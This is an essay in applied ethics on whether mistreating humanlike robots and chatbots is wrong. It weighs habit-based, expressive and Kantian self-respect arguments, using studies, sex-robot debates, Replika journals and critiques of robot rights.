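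The important question for Sweeney's objection is whether people feel protective towards robots they don't think have minds. Kuster, in *I saw it on YouTube*, collected responses from 160 people to four Boston Dynamics videos and one of a Roomba. People seemed to see a mind in a robot more because of its unexpectedly humanlike abilities than its looks, but its looks may have done more to make them feel compassion and want to protect it. This is tentative, but it fits Flattery's suggestion that our reactions need not follow our beliefs.

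Whether people see an act as mistreatment does not seem to depend only on a humanlike appearance. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports a comparison between a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet. On a scale from 0 to 1, perceived mistreatment averaged 0.61 when the aggression was only audible and 0.85 when it was also physical. The smart speaker, which lacks a humanlike face, scored at least as high as the robot when the interaction was physical. However, someone can judge that a speaker is being mistreated without feeling much for it.

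Briggs and Scheutz found in their first experiments that a robot's spoken protests and shows of emotion could make people behave more ethically (*Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*). Outside the laboratory, soldiers have become so attached to the robots they work with that they want a damaged one repaired rather than replaced.

Public reactions to Spot are also relevant. One commenter quoted by Coeckelbergh accepted that Spot was a machine but still objected: "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong". Another joked that this was how the robot uprising would start. In the same year, vandals in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a simple robot that had been hitchhiking with the help of strangers to test people's trust in robots. Many people were upset, and one wrote that America should "sit in the corner and think about what it's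 done". This reaction is weaker evidence than the reaction to Spot, because people had other reasons to be angry. The vandals had wrecked somebody's project and abused a trust that other drivers had honoured, and people might have been nearly as angry if the object destroyed had been a suitcase making the same journey.

Most of these studies are small or measure something only loosely related to morality, but their robots and methods differed widely, and many of the participants knew they were dealing with a toy. It is hard to deny that many people have moral reactions to robots they believe have no feelings. That counts against the simplest form of Sweeney's objection, that believing a robot has no feelings prevents any such reaction. But none of these researchers checked whether participants treated people worse afterwards.

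### From machines to people

Flattery wrote in 2023 that, as far as he knew, no study had shown that treating robots badly makes people treat other people badly. Some evidence about chatbots has appeared since then. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, recruited 200 people in the United States who supervised others at work and had them complete two writing and advice tasks with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT for its answers, to blame it and say it should be ashamed, to express anger, or to stay neutral. Each participant then wrote a short email to "Jamie", an imaginary subordinate who had admitted forgetting an important test on a new product.

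The participants were supposed to write this email without AI. To detect AI use, the researchers hid an instruction in white type to use the word "oblivious", and excluded nineteen replies that contained it, which left 151 observations. Two raters who did not know which group an email came from scored it from 1 to 5. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.08 for hostility, against 1.21 for emails from those who had praised it. The averages were 2.78 and 1.61 for disappointment, and 2.21 and 1.38 for negative emotion in general.

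The carry-over premise predicts this kind of result, and the participants produced it after scolding ChatGPT, which has no face. However, Bernays and colleagues report a difference only between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone. Blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, praising it may have made them kinder, or both. Someone defending a duty not to mistreat machines needs evidence that blame made people harsher. If only praise had an effect, the result would show that being nice to chatbots is good for us, but it would give us no reason yet to think that being nasty to them does any harm. Bernays and colleagues also do not report that people who had been angry with ChatGPT wrote worse emails.

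The delay was also short. A man who has just spent several minutes telling ChatGPT that its work is shameful will have the phrases ready when Jamie confesses to sloppy work, but he may well have forgotten them a few hours later. Flattery's premise is about how regularly mistreating machines affects people's dispositions over time, which a single session cannot show. The participants were also following instructions. If someone blames ChatGPT because a researcher tells him to, he may not be suppressing any sympathy, and in that case the result, even if real, did not come about in the way Flattery describes. A better test would follow people with and without a robot that begs for months, and compare how they respond to human distress at the beginning and at the end.

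### Video games and cruelty to animals

Because there is little direct evidence, both sides argue from comparisons. Critics tend to compare cruelty to robots with violence in video games. The American Psychological Association's 2020 resolution, which Flattery cites, reports that violent games are associated with more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and with less empathy and helpfulness. Dowsett and Jackson (2019), among others, found no such link. Nobody has conclusively shown that the games cause real-world violence, and Sweeney asks why we should expect the case against smashing robots to be any stronger.

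Flattery answers that no ethics board would approve the best experiment, in which researchers would give people violent games for months and then see whether they assaulted anybody. So it is not surprising that nobody has found the link, even if it exists. He also says that the findings on aggression make a link to violence somewhat more probable, but they could support his argument more directly. The habit argument is about treating people badly, and most bad treatment falls well short of assault. If violent games made players a little colder and ruder, that would already be carry-over of the kind he needs. Researchers can measure coldness and rudeness ethically, as Bernays and colleagues did with their emails, so the difficulty of studying assault does not excuse the lack of evidence about these. But the findings on aggression are disputed, and an association may also arise because aggressive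 people like violent games.

The games resemble robot smashing in an important way, because players know that nobody is getting hurt. If games made players worse anyway, that would be strong evidence against Sweeney, because it would show that knowing this does not protect us. If games were harmless, defenders could still point out that a robot is physically in the room, and that people seem to empathise more with physical things. Killing a character also takes only the press of a button, whereas the man in the garage has to swing at something that is holding up its arms.

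Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is the better comparison, because an animal has a body and reacts visibly to a blow. He cites substantial evidence that people who are violent to animals are more often violent to people. Darling points to laws in many American states that recognise a connection between animal abuse and child abuse. But these laws would make sense even if hurting animals had no effect on anybody's character. If the same angry man is likely to hit both the dog and the child, an inspector who finds a beaten dog has good reason to ask about the child.

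Sweeney, and Johnson and Verdicchio, object that cruelty to animals may be correlated with cruelty to people without causing it. A lack of empathy, for example, could lead a person to hurt both. Flattery accepts that this is probably true of some abusers but doubts that it is true of all. He adds that someone who already has too little empathy may lose more of it by being cruel. Both suggestions are plausible, but as he acknowledges, research has neither established nor ruled out that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people.

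Another difficulty would remain even with better research on animals. A person who tortures a dog believes, correctly, that the dog is in pain. If torturing dogs were proved to make people crueller to each other, the reason might be that they had got used to causing pain they believed to be real, in which case nothing would follow about robots. Flattery says the animal evidence is more relevant than the evidence about games because, on the habit argument, beliefs about sentience have nothing to do with the effect. But Sweeney denies that these beliefs are irrelevant, so Flattery cannot assume this in answering her. The animal evidence would support the carry-over premise only if we already had some other reason to think that belief makes no difference.

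### Does the act have to stand for violence against a person?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow says that raping humanlike robots could make real rape more likely only if the act represents real rape. He is mainly concerned with the moral meaning of such acts, but Flattery finds in his remark a possible objection to the habit argument. If an act against a robot affects how we treat people only when we think of it as an act against a person, then the man in the garage can avoid this effect by thinking of the robot as a machine.

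Flattery answers with a dilemma. If we unconsciously represent a person whenever we strike a humanlike robot, the man cannot avoid doing so by deciding to think of circuits, and the objection does not protect him. If we sometimes don't represent a person, Flattery thinks Sparrow's principle is false, because the experiments suggest that people can react morally to robots without representing anybody.

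The second half of this reply does not work. Flattery reads the principle as a claim about what changes our later conduct, but the experiments only show what people feel or do at the time. Someone could feel a pang about hammering a Microbug without picturing any living creature, and Sparrow's principle would still be true if such pangs never changed how anyone treated people. To refute the principle, Flattery would need a case in which people mistreated robots, did not represent a person in doing so, and treated people worse as a result. He has no such case, for the same reason he has no direct evidence for the carry-over premise.

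If Sparrow's principle is true, the habit argument may still apply to the worst cases. A man who gives the robot his ex-wife's name and hairstyle before he beats it is clearly representing a person, and most of us would worry more about him than about a student with a Microbug. But the argument would then depend on what the owner has in mind, and a law that protected robots based on their appearance would often fail to account for that.

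### Beer and police work

Flattery also considers an objection to the premise that we ought not to do things that make us more likely to treat people badly. Drinking more than a beer or two can have that effect, and so can a stressful job such as policing. If we ban the mistreatment of robots because of this premise, it seems we should also ban these, which hardly anyone wants to do.

He answers that only very lifelike robots raise the concern, so the habit argument alone would not give us reason to ban "pilsners and police officers". He adds that the same worry applies to indirect arguments in general and to many other moral principles. But the premise under attack does not mention robots, even though the argument's conclusion is only about them. If the premise supports a ban on smashing robots, its supporters have to explain why it does not also support a ban on beer.

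They can do so if, like Flattery, they treat the premise as giving a reason that other reasons may outweigh. We would lose a lot by having no police officers, whereas a man loses very little by leaving his robot alone. The premise even gives sensible results about drinking if we read it as a personal duty. Someone who turns nasty after three beers ought to stop at two, and the father in the earlier example ought not to drink at all before his children come home.

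Anderson's version has a bigger problem, because she asks only whether there is "any chance" that people's behaviour will suffer. Ordinary activities such as long commutes and competitive games also carry some chance of that. If the law should consider the size of the risk, alcohol is a far stronger candidate for a ban than robot smashing, because the evidence linking it to violence is much better. Yet most countries let adults drink at home and punish them for driving afterwards, when the danger to others is clear. By that standard, a ban on smashing one's own robot would need much better evidence than anyone has yet produced. A legislature worried in the meantime could start with manufacturers, since Flattery himself concludes that we have a reason to build fewer robots that seem to feel pain.

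## Can mistreating a humanlike robot insult people if nobody is harmed?

Unlike the habit argument, the expressive argument doesn't depend on a psychological claim that nobody has yet established. If the argument works, a man who mistreats a humanlike robot shows disrespect for the people the robot resembles, even if he treats everyone well for the rest of his life.

The best-known version comes from chapter 8 of Nyholm's book *Humans and Robots* (2020). *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots*, by Gordon and Nyholm, restates its main example, in which someone builds a robotic copy of you and then hits or kicks it. You might well regard this as degrading and as an attack on your dignity, although nobody has touched you. The book extends the idea to humanlike robots in general. According to Farina's (2022) review, *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots*, it concludes that if a robot looks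 or behaves like a human being or an animal, we should treat it with some restraint, out of respect for human beings or other beings with moral status. Nyholm thinks we owe the robots themselves nothing until they develop an inner life like ours or an animal's.

Unlike Farina, Morales (2023), in *A Review of Humans and Robots*, reads the book as saying that we ought to treat humanoid robots considerately because of the agency they exhibit. But then the robot would have a claim of its own, and the argument would no longer be indirect. Farina's reading fits better with the restatement Nyholm co-wrote, where the worry is disrespect towards the human beings the robots look or act like. In a later chapter, Nyholm distinguishes between robots that have morally relevant properties, robots that imitate them and robots that represent them. The expressive argument requires only that robots represent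 these properties, as a portrait can represent a thoughtful woman without having thoughts or behaving as if it had them.

Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A humanlike robot represents people: a particular person, a group, or human beings in general.
2. Someone who does to a representation of people what would degrade the people themselves shows contempt for them.
3. We owe it to people not to show contempt for them, even if it does them no harm.
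4. So we owe it to people not to do to humanlike robots what would degrade people.

### When does a robot represent a person?

Sparrow (2017) gives the most careful answer. In *Robots, rape, and representation*, he asks whether it would be wrong to build realistic female robots that refuse sex, for customers who want to override the refusal. Such a robot feels nothing and has no will to override, so Sparrow says the act can count as "rape" only in the sense that it represents the rape of a woman. He therefore has to explain when an act with a robot represents an act with a person.

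Sparrow first argues that a robot must resemble a woman to represent one, so a robot shaped like an alien does not, whatever anyone does with it. A user might object that his robot looks like a woman but represents only a robot, and that the critics are the ones confusing machines with women. Sparrow finds this disingenuous when the robot has a woman's body and cries out that the user is raping it. Nobody can rape a robot, so the scene can only refer to a woman.

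He grants that a few people desire robots *as robots*, not as substitutes for anyone. But he argues that what they do still represents sex with a woman, because the meaning of an act, like the meaning of a word, depends on how a community understands it. That could be determined by what most people would in fact conclude if they learned of the act, or by what a well-informed, representative member of the community would conclude. On either test, an enthusiast cannot change the meaning just by deciding to, at least while few people share his tastes.

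The garage robot seems to pass both tests. It has a face, raises its arms and begs, and most people who saw a film of the scene would think of a man beating someone to death. Sparrow suggests that engineers break this connection by making sex robots look so much like machines that acts with them represent only acts with robots. He adds that a robot can represent people through its voice or movements, so a plain metal casing might not be enough if the machine still begged like a man.

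### Effigies, portraits and crash-test dummies

Protesters who burn an effigy of a president don't physically harm him, but they mean to insult him, and he will take it that way. A woman who finds her portrait in the office corridor with the eyes gouged out has also been insulted. She may be frightened too, but the insult is separate from the fear. If she learned that the vandal had since died, she would have nothing left to fear, but he would still have insulted her.

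These cases support the idea that treating a representation of people with contempt can insult them. But the effigy has a name on it and a crowd around it, and the garage robot has neither. The president may also deserve contempt, so showing it is not always wrong.

A crash-test dummy is a bigger problem for the argument. Engineers give it a human shape and weight, strap it into a car and drive it into a wall, and nobody feels insulted. The dummy does represent us, but the engineers smash it because they care what happens to us. So the premise about contempt is false as it stands, since someone can do terrible things to a representation of people out of concern for them.

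One of Sparrow's examples suggests how to repair the premise. He imagines police and soldiers training with cheap humanoid robots as targets, and a passer-by who sneaks up on one of the robots and shoots it to find out what killing somebody is like. Sparrow uses the example to question whether such acts cause real violence, but it also bears on what they mean. The trainee and the passer-by do the same thing to the robot, but the trainee could explain to anyone why he needs a human-shaped target, whereas the passer-by wants to experience something like killing a person. A better premise, then, is that someone shows contempt for people when he *relishes* doing to a representation of them what would degrade the people themselves. Under this premise, the engineers don't show contempt, and the technician who tests how robots break probably doesn't either.

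### To whom do we owe it?

If a robot copies a particular person, we can say whom its mistreatment disrespects. Nyholm notes that some androids, such as Geminoid HI-5, are robotic twins of real people, while others, such as Erica, are not modeled on anyone real. A man who beats Geminoid HI-5 for fun gives its human twin reason to complain, but Erica has no human twin who could make that complaint.

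For robots like Erica, a defender of the view that mistreatment insults people can say that it insults a group. Sparrow thinks that simulating rape with a robot expresses disrespect for women. This is plausible because some men do believe that a woman's refusal doesn't count, and the robot's user acts out that belief for pleasure. Someone who bought a robot that looked like a member of a persecuted minority in order to whip it would also be acting out contempt that already exists.

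It is less plausible that someone who hits a robot that merely looks human disrespects human beings in general. Farina says that on Nyholm's view the harm is to the humanity in all of us, which would mean that we owe it to everybody not to hit such robots. The idea makes sense, since a person can despise the whole human race and say so. But most people who hit a humanoid robot are not expressing contempt for humanity, to which they belong, and it is hard to say what complaint any one of eight billion people would have against them. The argument works best for robots that resemble a particular person or a group that people already treat with contempt.

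### Does the formula of humanity require it?

In *Sven Nyholm*, another review of the book, Sand (2020) complains that Nyholm does not commit himself. Nyholm writes that Kant's formula of humanity "could" require us to treat some robots with a degree of respect, and Sand asks whether it does. Sand also expects readers who are not Kantians to struggle to find a reason to accept the formula at all.

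The complaint about "could" is fair, and Nyholm had reason to hesitate. The formula forbids treating people merely as means, and someone who kicks your robotic copy is not obviously using *you* as a means to anything. Kantians do better to start from the duty of respect in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which, as Gordon and Nyholm point out, forbids degrading other people. Kant says that we can't always help looking down on somebody inwardly, but that it is an offence to show it. That would cover mocking a man behind his back, even though he may never hear of it and the mocker may not be using him for anything. Whether it covers kicking his robotic copy depends on the premise that the kick shows contempt for him, and Kant does not say whether it does.

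Sand's worry about other readers is less serious for the expressive argument than for the book. Most people think it is wrong to mimic a colleague's stammer when he is out of the room, and they don't need the formula of humanity to think so. A strict consequentialist will say the mimicry is harmless if it affects nobody, but that is an objection to deontological arguments in general, whether or not they concern robots.

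### Does the wrong lie in the meaning or in its effects?

Sparrow argues that robots built for simulated rape may lead to more real rapes, that they express disrespect for women, and that enjoying them shows a serious defect of character. He finds the first argument persuasive. Companies spend billions linking their products with pleasure because it works, he says, and these robots link rape with pleasure. But he admits that decades of research on pornography and violent games have produced no consensus, so he also wants an objection that would hold even if the robots changed nobody's behaviour. An advertisement recommends a product even if it sells nothing, and he thinks a man who enjoys simulated rape similarly endorses real rape, which amounts to "something akin to complicity".

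The usual reply is that fantasy takes place inside a "magic circle", where ordinary moral judgements don't apply. Someone who enjoys a murder mystery does not approve of murder. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, since art would become fraught if every thought it provoked committed us to something. But people condemn racist representations without first studying their effects, and he sees no good reason to treat sexist ones differently.

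Both observations seem right, and the repaired premise about contempt explains why they are compatible. The reader of a murder mystery mostly wants to know who did it, and would enjoy the book just as much if the victim died quickly or the crime were a theft. Fiction is a weaker excuse when the pleasure comes from the victim's degradation, as it does for a man who pays extra for a robot that screams.

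Sparrow himself does not rely on this. He concedes that unless enjoying these representations affects behaviour, only virtue ethics can support the claim that enjoying them is wrong. On this view, taking pleasure in simulated rape over a long period reveals a person to be sexist, intemperate and cruel, whether or not he ever acts on it. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) returns to this view and to the odd asymmetry that tormenting a robot dog can apparently show that someone is cruel, while patting one doesn't make him kind.

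By moving to virtue ethics, Sparrow gives up more than he needs to, because a vice is a flaw in the person who has it and does not necessarily wrong anyone else. Two men who swap racist jokes in a parked car show bad character, but they also seem to deny the people in the jokes the respect they owe them.

Danaher began with meaning alone and later came to think that the effects matter most. Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, argued for criminalising robots designed to replicate these acts, even if nobody is harmed. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, finds that many objections to sex robots share a different structure:

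1. Sex robots represent ethically problematic sexual norms.
2. If they do, developing or using them will have bad consequences.
3. So developing or using them will have bad consequences, and we should probably do something about it.

One of Danaher's examples comes from the lawyer Sinziana Gutiu. She expects most sex robots to look like a stereotype of the ideal woman and never to refuse. They would therefore represent women as always available, which she thinks would undermine recent reforms of consent law and encourage some users to withdraw from other people. Danaher largely accepts her claim about what the robots would represent, but he thinks it is exceptionally hard to know in advance whether the consequences would be as bad as she fears. For instance, some people argue that the robots would give users a safe outlet. He recommends treating the robots' development as a social experiment,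 under ethical standards like those for medical trials.

Danaher's account of why symbols matter creates a difficulty for the expressive argument. He follows the philosopher Andrew Sneddon, who thinks symbols are valuable because they govern how people relate to one another. Sneddon distinguishes this value from that of benefits and harms, and from that of rights and duties. If Sneddon is right, a robot can be a vile symbol even if its owner has not failed in a duty to anyone. The expressive argument therefore needs its third premise, that we owe it to people not to show contempt for them. Symbols matter to that duty because they are one way we show contempt.

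### What if the meaning changes?

Danaher thinks the consequences are decisive because the meaning of sex robots is not fixed. Designers could remove the offensive features, for example by programming a robot to refuse at random and to signal clearly when it is willing. Sparrow sees a dilemma, because if a realistic female robot can refuse, some users will ignore the refusal, but if it never refuses, it represents a woman who never refuses sex.

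The meaning people give an act can also change. Danaher takes his examples from the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski. Among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband pays his wife after sex as a sign of respect. According to Herodotus, the Greeks burned their dead to honour them and were horrified that the Callatians ate theirs, while the Callatians thought burning treated the dead like rubbish. The Fore of Papua New Guinea also ate their dead out of respect, but they caught a deadly infection from the brains, which gave them strong moral reasons to change what counted as respect. Danaher concludes that if sex robots turned out to do good, we might likewise have reason to change what they mean.

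But the present meaning can still matter. A Greek who served his father's body as food at a funeral in Athens would have dishonoured him, and the fact that the Callatians did the same would not have excused it. Words are just as conventional, and people still insult each other with them. The example of the Fore shows that a convention can do so much harm that people ought to change it. The convention against beating humanlike robots for fun does the man in the garage almost no harm, because he can simply leave the robot alone. It would do far more harm if people felt that they could never scrap a robot that begged.

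Meanings also change without anyone arguing for it. English crowds still burn effigies of Guy Fawkes, a Catholic conspirator of 1605, every November. The custom was once openly anti-Catholic, but most families at a bonfire today neither intend an insult to Catholics nor see one. Shop workers pull the arms off mannequins all the time, and if humanlike robots become as familiar as mannequins, smashing one may no longer represent violence against a person. We would still have a duty not to show contempt for people, but that duty would no longer rule out smashing robots.

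A more serious problem with letting the community decide the meaning is that communities can be wrong about what is insulting. In a segregated town, most white residents might feel insulted if a Black man refused to step off the pavement for them, but he would not have wronged them, however sincere their feeling. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge, on whom both Sparrow and Danaher draw, has a stricter test. As Gordon and Nyholm report it, some representations have a social meaning that it is not morally reasonable to deny.

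A robot that cries rape passes this test, because so many women have been raped, and so many people have refused to believe them, that nobody can reasonably claim the scene has nothing to do with women. It is harder to find a history that gives such a definite meaning to hitting a machine that looks vaguely human, so an owner who says his blows had nothing to do with people may be right.

### Robots that resemble children

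Gordon and Nyholm test Kantian ethics on sex robots that resemble children. Most people find the idea of such robots repugnant. Gordon and Nyholm construct one argument that Kantians can explain what is wrong with it and another that they can't.

On the permissive side, Gordon and Nyholm start from the claim that only rational, autonomous beings with dignity belong to the moral community. The robots are neither rational nor autonomous, so they don't belong, and using them violates no direct duty. They add that the act would then be "not, strictly speaking, immoral on Kantian terms". But this doesn't follow, because an act that violates no direct duty may still violate an indirect one. Gordon and Nyholm then consider the worry that users would become more dangerous to real children, and reply that the evidence is unclear.

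The opposing argument starts from the formula of humanity, which also covers the humanity in oneself. On this argument, people who use these robots show great insensitivity to important moral issues and so treat their own humanity as a mere means to questionable ends. People should therefore not use the robots. Gordon and Nyholm doubt that such insensitivity amounts to misusing oneself. They add that the reasoning resembles Kant's condemnation of all sex outside marriage, from which many Kantians now want to distance themselves.

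Gordon and Nyholm then try the expressive argument, that using these robots degrades real children. They object that young children would not understand what such a robot was for, and so could not feel degraded by it. If an act can disrespect only people who are able to see it as disrespectful, the argument works for robots that resemble adults but hardly at all for robots that resemble children. It would have to rely on how adults feel on the children's behalf, which they regard as a very loose sort of Kantianism. They conclude that the Kantian approach is inconclusive and that virtue ethics or utilitarianism would deal with the problem better.

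The expressive argument gives Kantians a better answer to this difficulty than Gordon and Nyholm allow. If the staff of a nursing home put a clown's nose on a woman with advanced dementia and laugh at her, they degrade her even though she doesn't understand what they are doing, and her helplessness makes it worse. Likewise, the fact that small children can't understand the insult doesn't excuse an adult who uses the robot. Other adults disapprove of the act because it presents children as fit for sexual use, and it would be disrespectful for that reason even if everyone in a particular town thought it was fine.

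### Playing the tyrant

A different Kantian argument concerns what the owner of an obedient machine does to himself. Rini (2023) develops it for chatbots in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, arguing that they endanger our autonomy, our capacity to govern ourselves by reasons, because they seem like people but do almost anything we tell them.

Rini draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss boys play marbles. He found that children who helped to make and maintain the rules followed them better than children who saw the rules as orders from above. She also takes from him the idea that one-sided authority weakens the person who has it. Parents who never have to explain an order stop asking themselves whether it is a good one and start acting on whim. We face the same temptation with chatbots, because companies design them to comply and apologise. Rini fears that after years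 of ordering them about, we will be less able to govern ourselves. She therefore thinks we should at least sometimes ask for their opinions, invite them to disagree and take their arguments seriously, although she is sure that they have no minds. Some philosophers think that deferring to a machine in this way would itself violate self-respect.

Rini says that her argument, unlike Kant's about the dog, concerns what we do to ourselves rather than how we will later treat other people. It would therefore apply even to a castaway whose only company was an obedient machine. But it is still a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin. The games of marbles show how rules affect the children who have to follow them, and we can infer little from them about people who give orders. Most chatbot users also spend the rest of the day among people who answer back, which may be all the practice they need.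 And because her argument is about years of habit, it gives hardly any reason to object to a single act.

Someone could instead argue that acting like a tyrant is beneath a person, whatever effect it has on him. Imagine a man who programs his household robot to kneel and beg for forgiveness whenever it spills his coffee. He is pleasant to everyone he meets, and this habit never changes that. He would still be ashamed if his friends found out, and he would have reason to be, because he is using a machine's imitation of submission to feel that he is above somebody.

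On Kant's view, a person's worth lies in a dignity shared with every other person, so this man has mistaken the source of his own worth. That is a failure of self-respect even if it never gets any worse. An actor who plays a tyrant doesn't make this mistake, and neither does a customer who snaps at an automated phone line because he is in a hurry.

### The garage without an audience

Suppose a man smashes a humanlike robot in his garage. The robot resembles nobody in particular, and no one will ever find out. He insults nobody, because an insult needs someone to receive it, but he could still show disrespect, as a mortuary attendant can to a dead man. Danaher notes that a symbol can exist without anyone trying to communicate by it. On Sparrow's account, the act means whatever people would conclude if they learned of it, so keeping it secret doesn't change its meaning.

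The absence of witnesses does, however, weaken the case for holding the man to the public meaning of his act. Someone who spits on a flag in a town square knows how the people around him will take it, so he can hardly object if they hold him to that meaning. Nobody sees the man hammer the robot. If he is only testing how robots break, his neighbours would be misunderstanding him if they saw it and were horrified, and it seems unfair to condemn him for a misunderstanding that never happened.

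If a man hits a robot because it feels like hitting a person, he knows what he is doing without his neighbours telling him. If the robot has his ex-wife's face, he disrespects her. But if it merely looks human, the expressive argument gives at most a weak reason to think that he fails to respect anyone else.

The version of the self-respect argument that does not depend on predictions covers that last case better. It requires neither a witness nor a particular person whom the robot resembles, because the man fails to respect himself. If he smashes the robot for the pleasure of hearing it beg, the act is wrong even if he does it only once, in secret, to a machine that looks like no one. The argument does not count against the technician, who gets no pleasure from the begging. A defender who wants to condemn his work too would have to show that the public meaning of an act binds people even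 when they are alone.

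## Could respect for people require treating robots as things?

The man who programs his robot to kneel thinks too highly of himself, but people can also fail in self-respect by thinking too highly of the robot, even when they are kind to it. For example, a woman might miss her sister's birthday dinner because her companion robot said it would be lonely without her. Worries like this about people's dignity or welfare lead several writers to conclude that we should treat humanlike machines more like things.

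### Who can make claims on us?

The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You can demand that he move, and he ought to do so and normally apologise. You don't have to persuade him that the world would be better with less pain in it, or hope that he likes you enough to care. Second-personal respect means recognising that another person has this authority to make claims on you, and taking those claims seriously. If the man on your foot thinks your demand is unjustified, he can respectfully refuse by giving you his reasons, but he can't just ignore you.

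Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) use this idea in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* to object to how people use chatbots. A demand makes sense only if the person who receives it can understand it and act on it because it is justified. So whoever makes or accepts a demand treats the other party as a fellow member of the moral community. Between people, this recognition is mutual. If you grant somebody authority over you and get none in return, you submit to them. Chatbots cannot recognise anybody's authority, because they cannot respond to moral reasons. People who behave as if a chatbot could make claims on them therefore put themselves beneath it, even if unintentionally, and so fail to respect their own dignity.

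They compare the chatbot to Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula supposedly wanted to make a consul. A horse in the senate may be funny, but having to seek its advice would humiliate the senators. Similarly, thanking a toaster is harmless play until somebody insists that you do it sincerely. In their view, chatbots are becoming more like the toaster you must thank, because people can hardly avoid them in ordinary life.

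Van der Rijt and colleagues don't object to every use of chatbots. They think asking one for the weather forecast in Oslo is like using a cash machine, but asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable already treats it as capable of judgement. They compare asking a chatbot for advice about life to asking a cash machine for it. A customer who complains wants someone to acknowledge the wrong as well as a refund, and a chatbot can produce the words "I'm very sorry" without acknowledging anything. In *Thinking for Yourself*, Lanzing, Nys and Smits raise a related Kantian worry that people who let AI help them decide how to vote express disrespect for their own rationality.

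The example of complaints is convincing, but the company is at fault, just as Caligula, not the senators, is to blame for their humiliation in the legend. A railway that sends angry passengers to a chatbot refuses to listen to them, and the passengers don't demean themselves by using the only channel available. The objection to asking a chatbot for reliable sources is weaker. A driver who lets a satnav choose her route relies on it completely without accepting that she owes it anything. People may be foolish to rely on a chatbot's choice of sources, but they can likewise do so without submitting to it.

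The step about reciprocity has a further problem. A midwife who apologises to a newborn for her cold hands doesn't debase herself, although the baby can't recognise her authority or anyone else's. If the reason is that the baby matters and the chatbot doesn't, then the user's behaviour is wrong because he is mistaken about what matters, not because the chatbot fails to reciprocate. This also better explains an example in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, in which someone gives up saving for retirement to buy luxury food and toys for their pets. The woman who misses her sister's birthday makes a similar mistake when she puts a robot's imitation of loneliness before her sister.

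### Two weeks with Replika

This can happen with real chatbots. Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend, partner or mentor, is advertised as a companion "who cares". Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) mention a study of online discussions, which found that some users attended to their Replika's supposed needs even at the expense of their own.

In September 2023 each of the three set up a free account and kept a journal for about two weeks. They knew how such systems work, and they often found the conversation stupid or irritating. But one began to feel sorry for her Replika, which kept getting confused and apologising, and she bought it some jeans. She also delayed dinner by half an hour to see what it would say next.

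Monti and colleagues argue that Replika dehumanises its users in three ways. It invites them to confide in something that cannot be vulnerable or care in return, so they receive a simulation in exchange for real trust. It may lower their expectations of friendship and love, which could affect how they treat other people. It also replaces human company with a product. The researchers do not expect better software to solve the first problem, since a more fluent chatbot would still have no needs.

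Three people's journals can show that someone who knows better may still pity a chatbot, but not that Replika harms its users' dignity. The three also started with the hypothesis that dehumanisation would apply. The first charge seems too broad, because people have long confided in diaries, which give nothing back. But Replika, unlike a diary, claimed to love its user and sent a blurred selfie that she had to pay to see. That gives users a good complaint against the company, whether or not they have failed to respect themselves.

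Monti and colleagues also cite Shin and Kim (2020), who found that people more inclined to see machines as human also seem more inclined to dehumanise other people. If the first tendency caused the second, encouraging people to treat robots like people might make them treat each other worse, contrary to the habit argument. But loneliness could explain both tendencies, and the correlation between them does not establish a cause, just as the correlation between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people does not.

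### Time, money and accountability

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Bryson (2010) is more concerned with what robots take from people. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she thinks having servants is good as long as no one is dehumanised. People have limited time and attention for relationships, so whatever they give to a robot they cannot give to each other. Robots are also tempting company, because someone who embarrasses himself in front of one can delete its memory of the event. When she worked on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, colleagues told her unplugging it would be unethical, even though it didn't work at all.

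She also worries about responsibility. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. She thinks companies and armies could avoid blame more easily if people came to regard robots as responsible for what they do.

Bryson's argument leaves room for some kindness to robots. She accepts that people will name and pet them, and that emotional attachment to a robot may do some isolated people good. She also has little reason to object to restraint, since the man in the garage takes no time away from anybody by putting down his hammer. She says that people can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a car or a piano, by damaging it wastefully, and she compares this to taking a sledgehammer to a rare car, which we disapprove of but allow. In her words, we have obligations "regarding robots, but not really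 to them". This is Kant's distinction, although she recognizes far fewer obligations regarding robots than defenders of the habit argument do.

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, share her priorities but, like Gunkel, reject her talk of slaves. They argue that to call a robot a slave, we must first think of it as the kind of being that someone could dehumanise. They think robots are not the kind of thing to which we could deny rights, because they are artefacts that people use to deal with the world and each other.

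Birhane and van Dijk reject robot rights, yet they leave room for indirect duties. They compare the robot to the actor who pretended to receive shocks in Milgram's obedience experiments. Nobody harmed the actor, but some participants were distraught afterwards because they thought they might have killed a man. Likewise, Birhane and van Dijk say, mistreating a robot slave does the robot no injustice, and the only possible victims are perhaps society and the person who has made himself a slave owner. The comparison is imperfect, because Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real and the man in the garage knows that his robot feels nothing. Birhane and van Dijk also say that we can respect people by looking after things, such as a gift we take care of for the giver's sake.

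Birhane and van Dijk later made a legal argument with the lawyer Frank Pasquale in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). The three think the best precedent for robot rights is corporate rights, which they say have weakened workers, consumers and voters. They call the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen" that hides the harm companies do with AI. They fear that companies could program machines to claim a right to be left alone by the state, and so escape responsibility for what the machines do.

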